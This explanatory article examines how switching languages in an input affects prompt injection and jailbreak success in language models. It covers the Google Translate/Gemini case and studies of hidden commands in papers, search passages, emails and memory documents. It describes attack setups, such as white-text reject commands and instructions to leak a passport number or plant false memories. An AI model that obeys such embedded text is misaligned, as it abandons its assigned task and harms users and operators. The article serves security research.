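# How language switching in the input changes instruction following and safety behaviour in language models

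## What is language switching, and what does it mean for a model to obey text instead of processing it?

In work on large language models, language switching means any change of language within one input. An English request may come before a Japanese document, a user may move from Hindi to English between turns of a conversation, or a single sentence may mix Hindi and English words. Switching can affect what a model does as well as how well it writes. Depending on how the languages are arranged, a model may translate a question or answer it. It may also refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in another language.

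### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the tokens so far. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. In a typical application, the input starts with the developer's instructions (the system prompt), continues with the user's request, and includes any document, web page or email the request concerns. The model receives all of this as a single continuous stream (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*).

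Special markers divide the stream into stretches, each labelled with a role that identifies the source of the text: system, user, tool (material fetched from outside, such as a web page) or assistant (the model's own replies). Many recent models have another role for the reasoning they write before answering. In the order of authority that Ye and colleagues set out, system prompts outrank user messages, and the model should use tool output as information without following it as instructions.

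But the labels are tokens too, and they affect the model only because of its training. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C says that a model doesn't inherently distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. He contrasts this with a database, where a programmer can pass a customer's name through a separate slot that the database engine will never run as a command.

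Any distinction a model makes between text to obey and text to process comes from its training. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Given a question, a model at that stage may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers then use instruction tuning, training the model on requests paired with good responses until a request becomes a strong cue for a response. According to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, prompt injection is possible because the developer's prompt and the user's input are both ordinary text, so the model has only its past training and the wording to tell them apart.

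Suppose a developer builds a translator by instructing a model in English to translate whatever follows into English, and a user pastes in the Spanish for "What is the capital of Australia?" The model processes the text if it outputs that question in English, and obeys the text if it outputs "Canberra". Both outputs are fluent English, and instruction tuning has rewarded both translating on request and answering questions. The Spanish question is an *embedded instruction*, meaning an instruction inside the text a model is supposed to process. Nobody planted it, and Google Translate users have encountered the same failure with no attacker involved.

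The *instruction language* is the language of the request (English in this example), the *content language* is the language of the text to work on (Spanish), and the *response language* is the language the answer should be in (English).

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

*Prompt injection* means deliberately embedding an instruction in the text a model is given, so that the model follows it instead of its assigned task. Willison (2022) named it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, whose first example is a translation prompt that Riley Goodside had posted a day earlier. The prompt asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate English text into French, but the text told the model to disregard that request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

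Willison traced the weakness to the way developers built prompts, by joining a fixed instruction to untrusted text. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases whose queries are built the same way. He first hoped for an interface with separate fields for instructions and data, but in April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. An attacker doesn't need access to the system. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it.

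A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. It doesn't require text from a third party, since the person typing the harmful request is usually the user and wants the answer. Prompt injection instead changes the model's task. Willison (2024) argued for distinguishing the two. Under his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if it joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt.

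Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of security threats, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Some attacks do fit both categories. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when a user's message imitates text from a higher-ranking role.

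The separation still matters for reading results, because the two kinds of study measure different things. Jailbreak studies usually report a *compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Injection studies count how often the model carries out the embedded instruction, which may be harmless. Answering "Canberra" breaks no safety rule, so even perfect refusal training would not prevent it. Neither would a *guardrail model*, a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content, because there is nothing harmful to block.

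### Code-switching in human speech

Linguists call alternation between languages within a conversation or a sentence *code-switching*. Much of the groundwork comes from *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL* (Poplack, 1980), whose title quotes a speaker in the study switching mid-sentence. Poplack analysed 66 hours of recorded speech from 20 Puerto Rican residents of a single block in East Harlem, New York, and counted 1,835 switches between Spanish and English.

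Some switches fall between sentences, and whole sentences made up about 20% of the switches in her data. Tags, which are short additions such as "you know" that can go almost anywhere, made up a little over 22%. Other switches fall within a sentence, at the edge of a clause or phrase or around one inserted word, and single nouns made up about 10%. Switching within a sentence requires more command of both grammars. It made up 53% of the switches by speakers who reported being bilingual, against 31% for those who reported being mainly Spanish speakers.

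Almost none of the 1,835 switches produced an ungrammatical combination. Poplack's explanation, which she calls the equivalence constraint, is that speakers tend to switch at points where the word order of the two languages matches. Between an adjective and its noun is a poor place to switch, because English puts the adjective first and Spanish usually puts it second.

In a rival account, Myers-Scotton (2005) argues in *Uniform structure* that the languages in a mixed clause play unequal roles. One, the *matrix language*, supplies the grammatical frame, meaning the order of the parts and the markings that tie a subject to its verb. The other, the *embedded language*, contributes individual words or short self-contained phrases. Xhosa is the matrix language in one of her South African examples, which means "These children need to be treated like human beings". The English verb *treat* takes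 Xhosa affixes, including a prefix that agrees with the Xhosa word for children, while "like human beings" is entirely in English. Myers-Scotton limits the claim to "classic" code-switching and allows that a composite kind, in which both languages contribute to the frame, may be more common.

The two accounts differ on words like *treat*. In *The second decade (1973–1983)*, Poplack (2013) looked back on her own work and reported that most language mixing consists of single words, nearly all of which immediately take on the grammar of the receiving language. She counts these as borrowings and concedes that she misclassified many of them as switches in 1980. In her view, models built on insertion describe most mixed speech but miss the rarer switches of several words. She also wrote that after 33 years linguists still had not agreed on even the main categories.

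Usage in computing is looser still. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, use "code-switching" for alternating languages between sentences and "code-mixing" for blending them within one, but note that people often use the terms interchangeably. The broad sense, covering both, is the safer default. The paper also highlights *transliteration*, which means writing one language in another's script, such as Hindi in Latin letters. Transliteration is very common online and changes the script without necessarily changing the language.

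### Three situations that studies often blur

A prompt written entirely in another language involves no language switching. For example, the translator's developer might write the instruction in Spanish, and the user might paste Spanish text. If the model does worse than it would in English, it may simply be worse at Spanish.

The language can also change at a boundary between parts, as when an English instruction precedes Spanish text or a user changes language from one turn to the next. Each part is then ordinary prose in one language, and software may have joined the parts without any bilingual speaker being involved. Because no clause contains both languages, neither the equivalence constraint nor the concept of a matrix language applies.

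The languages can also mix inside a sentence. Natural text of this kind is scarce, so researchers often create it artificially. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of mixed text from standard test questions that exist in several languages. The first replaced nouns with their foreign equivalents, but only where the rules of Poplack and Myers-Scotton allowed it. The second replaced tokens at random, about 20% of them in one version of the procedure. Neither quite matches how the residents of East Harlem spoke, because the noun swaps look more like what Poplack now calls borrowing and the random swaps deliberately ignore grammar.

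Confusing these situations can lead to the wrong explanation. If an experimenter keeps the instruction in English and changes the content from English to Japanese, any change in the model's behaviour could come from the Japanese itself or from the mismatch between the two languages. Testing all four combinations of instruction and content language separates these effects.

| | English content | Japanese content |
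|---|---|---|
| **English instruction** | one language throughout | switch at the boundary |
| **Japanese instruction** | switch at the boundary | one language throughout |

If switching itself causes a failure, the failure should appear in both mismatched cells, whichever language comes first. If the cause is the model's weak Japanese, its performance should also drop on the all-Japanese prompt.

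### Why English dominates the training data

Weakness in a particular language is a serious rival explanation because models learn from much more text in some languages than in others. Developers take much of their pretraining data from the public web, where English's share of the text is far larger than its share of the world's speakers. Scientific papers and software documentation are mostly in English, even when their authors speak another language at home. A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text available for training, however many people speak it. Hausa and Javanese, for example, each have tens of millions of speakers but a small written presence online. Researchers have no agreed threshold for the term, so two studies may classify the same language differently.

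The imbalance appears in test scores even when languages aren't mixed. Mohamed and colleagues measured average accuracy on the unmixed versions of their reading, knowledge and inference tests. Mistral 7B, a small model from a French company, scored 0.57 in English and 0.35 in Arabic. ALLaM 7B, a model of similar size built with Arabic in mind, scored 0.58 and 0.51. Both models are dated, but the contrast suggests that much of the gap comes from training choices rather than the difficulty of Arabic.

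The token vocabulary also favours English, and Gupta and colleagues note that it often breaks words in scripts such as those of Hindi or Arabic into meaningless fragments. Later training favours English too, and they describe current safeguards as aligned on English data and brittle outside it.

### Activations, layers and directions

Test scores cannot show whether a model failed to understand a sentence or understood it and treated it as a command. To tell the difference, researchers look at the model's *activations*. An activation is the list of numbers the model holds for a token at a given step of its computation. Its length is fixed for each model, at 2,048 numbers in the Qwen model and 2,816 in the Gemma model that *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) covers. A single number need not mean anything by itself, but the whole list reflects the token in its context, so "bank" gets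 a different activation in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan.

The steps are the model's *layers*. Each layer takes the lists from the layer before, brings in information from earlier tokens, and passes on a new list for each token. Meaning tends to be easiest to read in the middle layers, so Ye and colleagues report mid-layer results by default. The measurements in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* come from layer 20 of the Qwen model and layer 16 of the Gemma model.

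An activation of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and a *direction* in that space is another list of 2,048 numbers. We find how far an activation *h* extends along a direction *v* of length 1 by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. In two dimensions, *h* = (3, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8) give 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Researchers often find useful directions by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that tells two or more sets of activations apart. Ye and colleagues trained probes on identical web text wrapped in different role labels, so that only the labels could account for any difference. On a correctly labelled conversation about gardening, their probe gave the model's reasoning tokens an average 85% probability of being reasoning, and the user's tokens 3%.

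A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation and observe the output. Subtracting 2.6 times *v* from *h* removes its component along *v*, leaving (1.44, −1.08), while adding a positive multiple of *v* increases that component. A *refusal direction* is a direction that separates refused requests from answered ones and that researchers can add or subtract to turn refusal on or off.

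The same methods apply to language. A *shared representation* is an internal pattern that stands for the same meaning whatever the input language, and a *language-specific representation* is a pattern active mainly for one language. The Spanish question about Australia's capital could involve a shared representation of what it asks and a language-specific representation of the fact that it is in Spanish.

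## What happened when Google Translate answered questions instead of translating them?

On 12 December 2025, Google Translate began using Gemini, Google's family of large language models, to translate text. Google wanted better translations of idioms and slang. Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, gives the example of "stealing my thunder", which makes little sense when translated word for word. The rollout started in the US and India and covered only translation between English and nearly 20 other languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Spanish, Hindi and German.

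Some iPhone users had already seen a menu offering "Fast" and "Advanced" translation. According to Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations*, Advanced used Gemini and at that point worked only between English and French or Spanish. By February 2026 the Translate website also had an Advanced option, and the older system was still available as "Classic".

Around then a Tumblr user called Argumate posted screenshots of Translate answering questions. Argumate had typed a question in Chinese and, on a new line, a request in English to answer it in parentheses as part of the translation. Sometimes Translate output the question in English, followed by an answer, but left out the English request. A faithful translation would have kept the request word for word, because it was already in English.

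This is the "Canberra" failure again, but set up on purpose, which makes it prompt injection even though the user planted the instruction.

### The replication of 7 February 2026

A member of the discussion forum LessWrong repeated Argumate's tests on 7 February 2026 and published the results in *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026). The tester used Firefox on Windows, signed in to a Google account, with a VPN that made the connection appear to come from Chicago. Translate again answered all of Argumate's questions instead of translating them, except one about Google's founders, which it refused to answer. The effect was unreliable, though, and Translate answered only about half the time when asked whether it thought it was conscious.

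The tester then varied the languages, layout and wording to find where the effect stopped.

| | Worked | Did not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Translation direction** | Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic or French into English | English into other languages |
| **Language of the added line** | English | French, German or Japanese |
| **Layout** | added line on a new line | added line run on after the question |
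| **Wording** | original wording, in parentheses, in brackets or in neither | paraphrases |

The subject of the question mattered much less. Translate gave 4 for two plus two and Paris for the capital of France, and it described the Tiananmen Square protests when asked what happened in Beijing in 1989.

The tester found the sensitivity to wording strange and offered two guesses. The original line might resemble the instructions Google used in fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), or it might be a phrasing that happens to work. Other people's results suggest that the wording mattered less than the table implies. One commenter on the post entered the opening of a Chinese sentence about two people going somewhere, followed by an English line asking for a 65-word version, and Translate wrote a short story about a trip to the park. When the line asked for a longer version, Translate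 tended to return the line itself as text. Android Central's *Google Translate's latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* describes a shortened line that also worked. Both variants referred to the translation, as the original line did, so perhaps the line has to look like a comment on the translation task. This is only a guess, because the tester did not list the paraphrases that failed.

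The tester took the model's "Yes" to the consciousness question as its default answer when chat training isn't influencing it. Krueger, a commenter, objected that a model trained on text written by conscious people will tend to produce such sentences anyway. Another commenter thought the model was inventing sample answers, since other answers described it as a teacher and left a placeholder for its hair colour.

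The label "base model" in the post's title is also doubtful. A base model has had only pretraining, but when the tester asked this one what it was, it answered that it was a large language model trained by Google. Developers teach models that kind of answer after pretraining.

### Failed attempts and Google's response

Several commenters could not reproduce the effect. One got the English line back unchanged whatever the question was. Another succeeded only after switching on automatic language detection, while a third failed on 10 February with and without it. An attempt in Chrome on an Android phone also failed. One commenter could still get answers in Firefox on a desktop computer, but when the same browser identified itself as a phone browser, Translate returned the English line instead of an answer.

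Translate answered some people's questions but not others', most likely because Google was giving different people different translation systems. One commenter who got no answers had Translate turn "Are you a large language model?" into French and back, received "Are you a tall language model?", and guessed that an older and much smaller model was responsible. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that the behaviour appeared only in Advanced mode. Haines's *Google Translate PWNED* supports this. Haines, who works in cyber security training, had no Advanced option, and Translate translated a Japanese question normally and ignored the instruction beneath it.

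A failed attempt is therefore hard to interpret, because Gemini may have treated the line as text to translate or may not have handled the request at all.

It is also unclear which Gemini model was involved. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that the system identified itself as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but warns against relying on that. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, partly because the system gave the year as 2024, and another suspected a smaller relative of Gemini. The Decoder also reports that a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator used the same technique to get instructions for making drugs and malware, which makes those cases jailbreaks as well as injections.

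Google had made no public comment by 9 February, according to Android Authority, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have commented or announced a fix. The LessWrong tester decided not to report the problem because Google's bug bounty for AI products excludes prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google considers a bounty programme the wrong format for content-related issues and asks people to report them through the products instead. Its security staff don't expect to fix prompt injection in general permanently. Gavish (2026), writing about Google's office software in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says this isn't a kind of problem you "solve" and then leave behind.

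Most of the known cases did little harm, since the people who got answers had asked for them. A line planted in a web page would be worse, because it could corrupt the translation for every visitor. The LessWrong tester raised this possibility but did not test web pages, documents or Google's programming interface. The potential audience is large, since Google said in April 2026 that more than a billion people a month ask it for translation help.

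### Did the line work because it was in English?

In the replication, the added line worked in English and failed in French, German and Japanese. Every time it worked, Translate was translating into English, so the line may have worked because it was in the output language rather than because it was in English. Android Authority noticed that the questions a user on X had added were also in the output language.

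Models may follow English commands more readily because instruction tuning includes so many English requests, or they may not treat text already in the output language as material to translate. A translator working into English can only copy an English sentence, so the model might more easily mistake it for a remark from the user, a form of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues study. If the second explanation is right, a French line should work just as well when the translation is into French.

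The failures from English into other languages help a little. If the tester kept the added line in English, which seems likely, then being in English was not enough to make the command work. The output-language explanation predicts that failure, because the line was in the source language. However, the question was also in English, so the input contained no change of language. Perhaps the line needs to be in a different language from the text around it, and that language need not be English.

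An English command can work even when the target language isn't English. In another of Willison's examples of the early attacks on GPT-3, the task was to translate English into Spanish, but the model obeyed an English line telling it to print "LOL". This may be weak evidence about Gemini, because GPT-3 was a general-purpose model and the prompt was entirely in English.

The failures with French, German and Japanese lines are weaker evidence than they look. Translating a line also changes its wording, and the tester had found that rewording the line in English broke the effect, so the French line may have failed because of its new wording rather than its language. Chance could also account for some of the failures. A variant that works half the time, like the consciousness question, will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight, and the tester did not say how many times they tried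 each variant. One person tested all the variants on one day, apparently in one place, using a model nobody has identified.

### A test that would separate the explanations

Taking English out of the translation task would separate the explanations. An experimenter could instruct a model to translate Japanese into French, then give it a Japanese question followed by a line asking for an answer. The experimenter would write that line in each of four languages and count how often the model answers the question, since each explanation predicts a different pattern across the languages.

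| Language of the added line | If English carries more force | If text in the output language is exempt from translation | If any change of language is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | more answers | few answers | more answers |
| **French** | few answers | more answers | more answers |
| **German** | few answers | few answers | more answers |
| **Japanese** | few answers | few answers | few answers |

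The test includes a German line because English and the output language could each make a line more likely to be answered. If both do, the English and French lines would get more answers than the German one. If all three got equally many answers, the change of language itself would be the better explanation.

The test also needs to control for the language of the developer's instruction. If that instruction is in English, an English line might succeed because it matches, even if English is not stronger in general. Repeating the test with the instruction in Korean would remove the match without favouring any of the four lines. Google's hidden instruction to Gemini, if there is one, is probably in English, so the February tests also could not separate the effect of matching it from the effect of English itself.

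Native speakers should write several versions of the added line in each language, so that the result doesn't depend on how well one English phrase translates. The experimenter should also run the Japanese question alone, because a model may answer some questions without the added line.

When the target language is French, the system should copy a French line unchanged and translate an English line into French. Counting every untranslated line as a failure would therefore overstate the French line's effect. Only an answer to the question should count as a failure.

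The number of runs matters because the effect is so erratic. An experimenter needs nearly 60 independent runs per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 50% and 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. Sixty runs of a single wording would measure that wording accurately but give little evidence about the language.

It would also be useful to test the English line before the Chinese question, as one commenter on the LessWrong post proposed, to see whether the command has to come last. The commenter thought equal success in both orders would show that the model processes text in both directions, as some older translation models do, and not only from left to right. But equal success wouldn't be enough to show this, because a left-to-right model also has the whole input before it produces the first word of the translation.

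Google Translate is poorly suited to these experiments. The original Gemini rollout did not include Japanese to French, so the older system might handle the request, in which case normal translations would not be evidence about Gemini. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using a fixed version of a known model with a translation prompt they can see. Controlled translation experiments have used other models to study embedded instructions.

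## Are embedded instructions obeyed more often in some languages than in others?

Researchers tested this question using translation about two years before the Google Translate case. Translation is convenient because it is easy to tell when a model answers a question instead of translating it. The 2024 results suggested that models are easier to distract in English. Later experiments tested hidden instructions in documents and conflicts between instructions in different languages. In most of them, the difference between English and other languages is smaller or depends on the model.

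### Translating questions into and out of English

In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) asked six families of language models, including GPT-3 and Llama 2, to translate questions into or out of English. They used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, an English test of whether models answer truthfully. They made German, French, Romanian and Russian versions with a dedicated translation model, which has no tendency to answer questions, and removed the bad translations by hand. Each question appeared once on its own and once after a line telling the model to answer it instead of translating it. The line was always in the same language as the question, so the text to translate never mixed languages.

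BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, measures how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference translation, so it can rate an answer to a question above a good translation of it. For a question about films banned in Australia, an answer scored 39 and a good translation scored 23. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore looked only at how each output ended. They counted an output as a translation if it ended in a question mark, as every reference translation does, and as a failure otherwise.

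This check is quick to compute, but it produces both false passes and false failures. When Llama 2 was given no example translation, it often repeated the English question instead of translating it, and so passed. Some models in T5, an older Google family, output only white space under attack and so failed, although they had not obeyed the embedded instruction.

On plain questions, the average score was 0.90 to 0.93 for translation into English and 0.71 to 0.75 for translation out of English. The added line lowered both.

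| Direction | Plain question | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| **German into English** | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| **English into German** | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| **French into English** | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| **English into French** | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Sun and Miceli-Barone concluded that questions distract a model more when they are in the language it knows best. They call this inverse scaling because performance gets worse as the amount of training text in a language increases, although more text normally helps.

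The averages only partly support that reading. English questions did go untranslated more often, but most of that gap existed without the added line. The line lowered the score about as much for questions in the other languages as for English ones. The drop was 27.5 points from German into English and 24.5 points from English into German, and about 19 points in both directions for French.

The gap is also hard to attribute to the questions being in English, because the source and target languages change together. Models were asked to translate English questions only into German, French, Romanian or Russian, and questions in those languages only into English. A model that writes poor Russian may fail at English to Russian for that reason alone. The averages for the two directions also cover different models, since T5 and its instruction-tuned version, FLAN-T5, translated only from English.

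This pattern is the opposite of the Google Translate case, where the trick worked when translating into English but not from English. But in that case the added line was in a different language from the question, so the results don't contradict each other.

### English attacks on Czech and Japanese translation

In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) ran a larger version on the systems entered in that year's WMT, an annual machine translation competition. For two language pairs that don't include English, Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese, they prepared one version of each attack in the source language and one in English. In the English version, both the question and the command were in English, so a system set up to translate Czech received an English text.

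They used five attacks. One was a direct command, like the one in the earlier study. The other four imitated the format of a translation prompt, showing a finished translation and then setting a new task. Some of these four included an example answer, and some were in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then sorted the outputs into translations, answers and everything else.

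The published comparison reports differences, and their sign is easy to misread. A positive number means that a measure was higher when the attack was in English, which is good for the share of translations and bad for the share of answers. This reading fits the researchers' statement that online systems lost the most from English attacks, since those systems have the negative scores for overall robustness.

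The table gives the change in the share of answers, in percentage points, when the attack was in English instead of the source language.

| Kind of system | Direct command | Imitated prompt | Imitated prompt with example | JSON | JSON with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose language models** | −23 | −12 | −19 | −12 | −24 |
| **Language models fine-tuned for translation** | +16 | +7 | +4 | +8 | +3 |
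| **Online translation services** | +17 | +9 | −2 | +1 | +3 |

General-purpose models, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, answered less often in every format when the attack was in English. Under the direct command, their share of translations was also 38 percentage points higher with English attacks. Miceli-Barone and Sun had included these attacks because they suspected that English would distract multilingual models more, but it distracted these models less.

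One possible reason is that the four example translations the competition's organisers put in each prompt made an English text look out of place in a Czech task. Another is that the models were good enough at English to treat the command as part of the text. Both explanations are guesses, and the comparison covers only two language pairs, with no error bars on the differences.

Online services did worse with English, mostly because fewer of their outputs were in the right language, not because they obeyed the English text. Under the direct command, their share of answers rose by 17 points. In the other formats, it rose by at most 9 points, while the share of outputs in the right language fell by 30 to 65 points. A service set to translate from Czech probably left much of the English text unchanged, which doesn't involve following a command.

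These services were then the most robust systems overall. Across all the language pairs in the competition, they answered an average of 14% of the questions under the direct command, compared with 26% for language models fine-tuned for translation and 46% for general-purpose models. Google moved Translate to Gemini the following year.

### Hidden instructions in papers, search results and emails

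Translation tasks make it hard to isolate the effect of an embedded instruction's language, because the task itself involves more than one language. If the model judges a document instead, experimenters can keep the task and the document in English and change only the language of the hidden instruction.

Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, hid instructions in 484 papers accepted by ICML, a large machine-learning conference. At the bottom of each paper's first page, they added a line in white text telling the reviewer to reject the paper and give it a low score. They tested the line in English and in machine translations into Japanese, Chinese and Arabic. The reviewer was a Llama 3 model running on a laptop, instructed in English to return a score out of 10 and a decision.

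The English line lowered the average score by 6.2 points, the Japanese line by 5.2 and the Chinese line by 4.2. The Arabic line left the average almost unchanged. With the English line, 52.5% of all the papers went from acceptance to strong rejection, compared with 42.4% with the Japanese line, 22.1% with the Chinese line and none with the Arabic line.

The Arabic line changed the decision on 37% of the papers, but almost as often for the better as for the worse, so the model seems to have reacted to the odd text without following the command. Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that developers' instruction training is weaker in some languages. Alternatively, the software that extracted the text from the PDF files may have scrambled the Arabic, which runs from right to left. The researchers do not mention checking for this.

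The paper, the reviewer's instructions and the required output in this experiment were all in English, which may be why the English embedded command worked best. The Japanese and Chinese commands also worked, so a command doesn't need to match the language around it to be effective.

Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, compared two models in a similar setting and got different results for English. The models judged how relevant a passage was to a search query, a task companies use to test search engines. The researchers added an instruction to the passage in one of eight languages and counted how often each model rated a passage as more relevant than human assessors had.

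| Language of the instruction | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| **No instruction** | 22% | 26% |
| **English** | 69% | 54% |
| **Russian** | 38% | 62% |
| **Vietnamese** | 28% | 54% |
| **Hebrew** | 28% | 51% |
| **Arabic** | 25% | 50% |
| **Thai** | 22% | 43% |
| **Irish** | 21% | 31% |
| **Swahili** | 18% | 35% |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, overrated far more passages when the embedded instruction was in English than when it was in any other language tested. Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba, overrated more passages with Russian instructions than with English ones, and as many with Vietnamese as with English. Both models received the same passages and instructions, so the difference must come from the models. The paper's significance test covers a different attack, so Qwen's higher rate for Russian than for English may be due to chance. The gap between 69% and 38% for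 GPT-OSS is much less likely to be.

In that other attack, Vo and colleagues inserted the search query itself into the passage, with no command. This raised the ratings by similar amounts in every language. GPT-OSS overrated 27% of passages when the query was in English, 28% when it was in Arabic and 30% when it was in Thai. The model evidently processed Arabic and Thai well enough to connect the query with the search, yet instructions in those languages had little or no effect on it, so the ability to process a language is apparently not enough for a model to follow instructions in it.

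In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind also found that translating attacks out of English usually weakened them. They simulated an assistant that reads a user's emails, one of which contained an instruction to send the user's passport number to an attacker. An automated search called TAP wrote and refined these attack texts in English against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no added defences. The researchers then translated the texts into German, Spanish, French and Chinese and measured their success again.

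Translation lowered the success of 74% of the attacks, especially the strongest ones. Some weak attacks became stronger, most of all in Chinese. Shi and colleagues describe this as a baseline and not a systematic study.

We would expect much of this pattern even if language made no difference. The search kept whatever English wording worked on Gemini, so the best texts succeeded partly because of their exact words, and almost any rewording would weaken them. Weak texts had more room to improve. The Google Translate tests had the same problem. Testing English paraphrases of the Gemini attacks alongside the translations would show how much of the loss comes from the change of language.

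### English instructions in documents in other languages

The reverse arrangement, with an English instruction inside a document in another language, is closer to what happened with Google Translate. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Hidden in Memory* on AI assistants that remember facts about their users between conversations. An attacker plants an instruction in a document, and the assistant that reads it saves a false fact about the user, which can affect what the assistant does weeks later.

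Most of their experiments used English documents, but for one they collected 200 documents, ten in each of 20 other languages. Most were BBC news articles, and half of the languages were low-resource. The planted instruction stayed in English. The table shows how often each assistant saved the false fact.

| Model | English documents | Documents in 20 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 99.4% | 99.0% |
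| **GPT-5.5** | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| **Kimi K2.6** | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 96.2% | 95.5% |

The language of the document made almost no difference, except for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Attack success rates rose by less than two points on Claude and Gemini, and had no room to rise on the two GPT models. Kimi was harder to attack with the non-English documents, but a weaker attack, disguised as a user review, succeeded more often with them (73.5% against 62.8%). The document sets also differ in more than language, since the English one drew on 15 kinds of source, including legal filings and code.

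So an English instruction doesn't seem to become more effective by standing out from text in another language. But Pulipaka and colleagues never translated the instruction, so their results can't show whether a Japanese instruction would have worked as well in a Japanese document.

In English, the wording of an embedded instruction strongly affected whether models obeyed it. Direct requests to save a fact succeeded about 96% of the time on Kimi K2.6 and 98% on GPT-5.4, while brief notes and indirect hints with the same content succeeded less than 10% of the time on both. Changing the punctuation and closing phrases around the request moved the average by about four points at most. A translation that turns a firm request into a polite hint could therefore make a language look safe when the model would obey a better translation. This problem could affect the studies of both peer review and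 search results, especially the peer review study, which used a machine translation of a single sentence.

The software around the model can matter just as much. GPT-5.5 saved the false fact in 97% of cases when Pulipaka and colleagues presented the document, system prompt and memory tool in OpenAI's style, compared with 3% in Anthropic's style and 1% in Google's. We therefore can't learn much about language by comparing success rates from different studies, so the useful comparisons are those within one study where only the language changes.

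Few studies have yet compared languages by how often current agents, which act through tools such as email, browsers and code, obey embedded instructions. *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, has 56 attacks, all in English. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (October 2026) varies only the language of the user's request, and it measures the verdicts of guardrail models, not whether an agent obeys embedded instructions.

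The one recent test that includes text mixing two languages is very small. Madhusudhanan (2026), in *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish*, gave the Indian model Sarvam-105B eight scenarios in English, Tamil and Tanglish, a mixture of Tamil and English. The model followed the embedded instruction in 5 of 16 runs in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish. These are too few runs to show that adding English to Tamil makes an instruction more effective. Even if all the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between English and Tamil would occur by chance about one time in six, and Madhusudhanan declines to rank the languages.

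### Conflicting instructions in 36 language pairs

*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) comes closest to separating the effects. The researchers gave models two contradictory instructions from sources of different authority, such as a system prompt and a user's message, or a user's message and a tool's output. The model should follow the source with more authority. Each instruction was in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi or Chinese, which gives 36 language pairs. They tested 13 models on 78,894 items in total.

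One of the four tasks closely resembles the Google Translate case. The instruction with more authority is to translate a passage, and the other is to answer a question about the same passage. The other three tasks involve conflicts over the answer's format, the persona the model should adopt, and an access code the model should require before granting entry.

Moon and colleagues measured how much of its normal performance a model keeps when a second instruction conflicts with the first. A model that translates 80% of passages correctly without a second instruction and 40% with one scores 50%. Dividing by normal performance avoids mistaking weak Hindi for disobedience.

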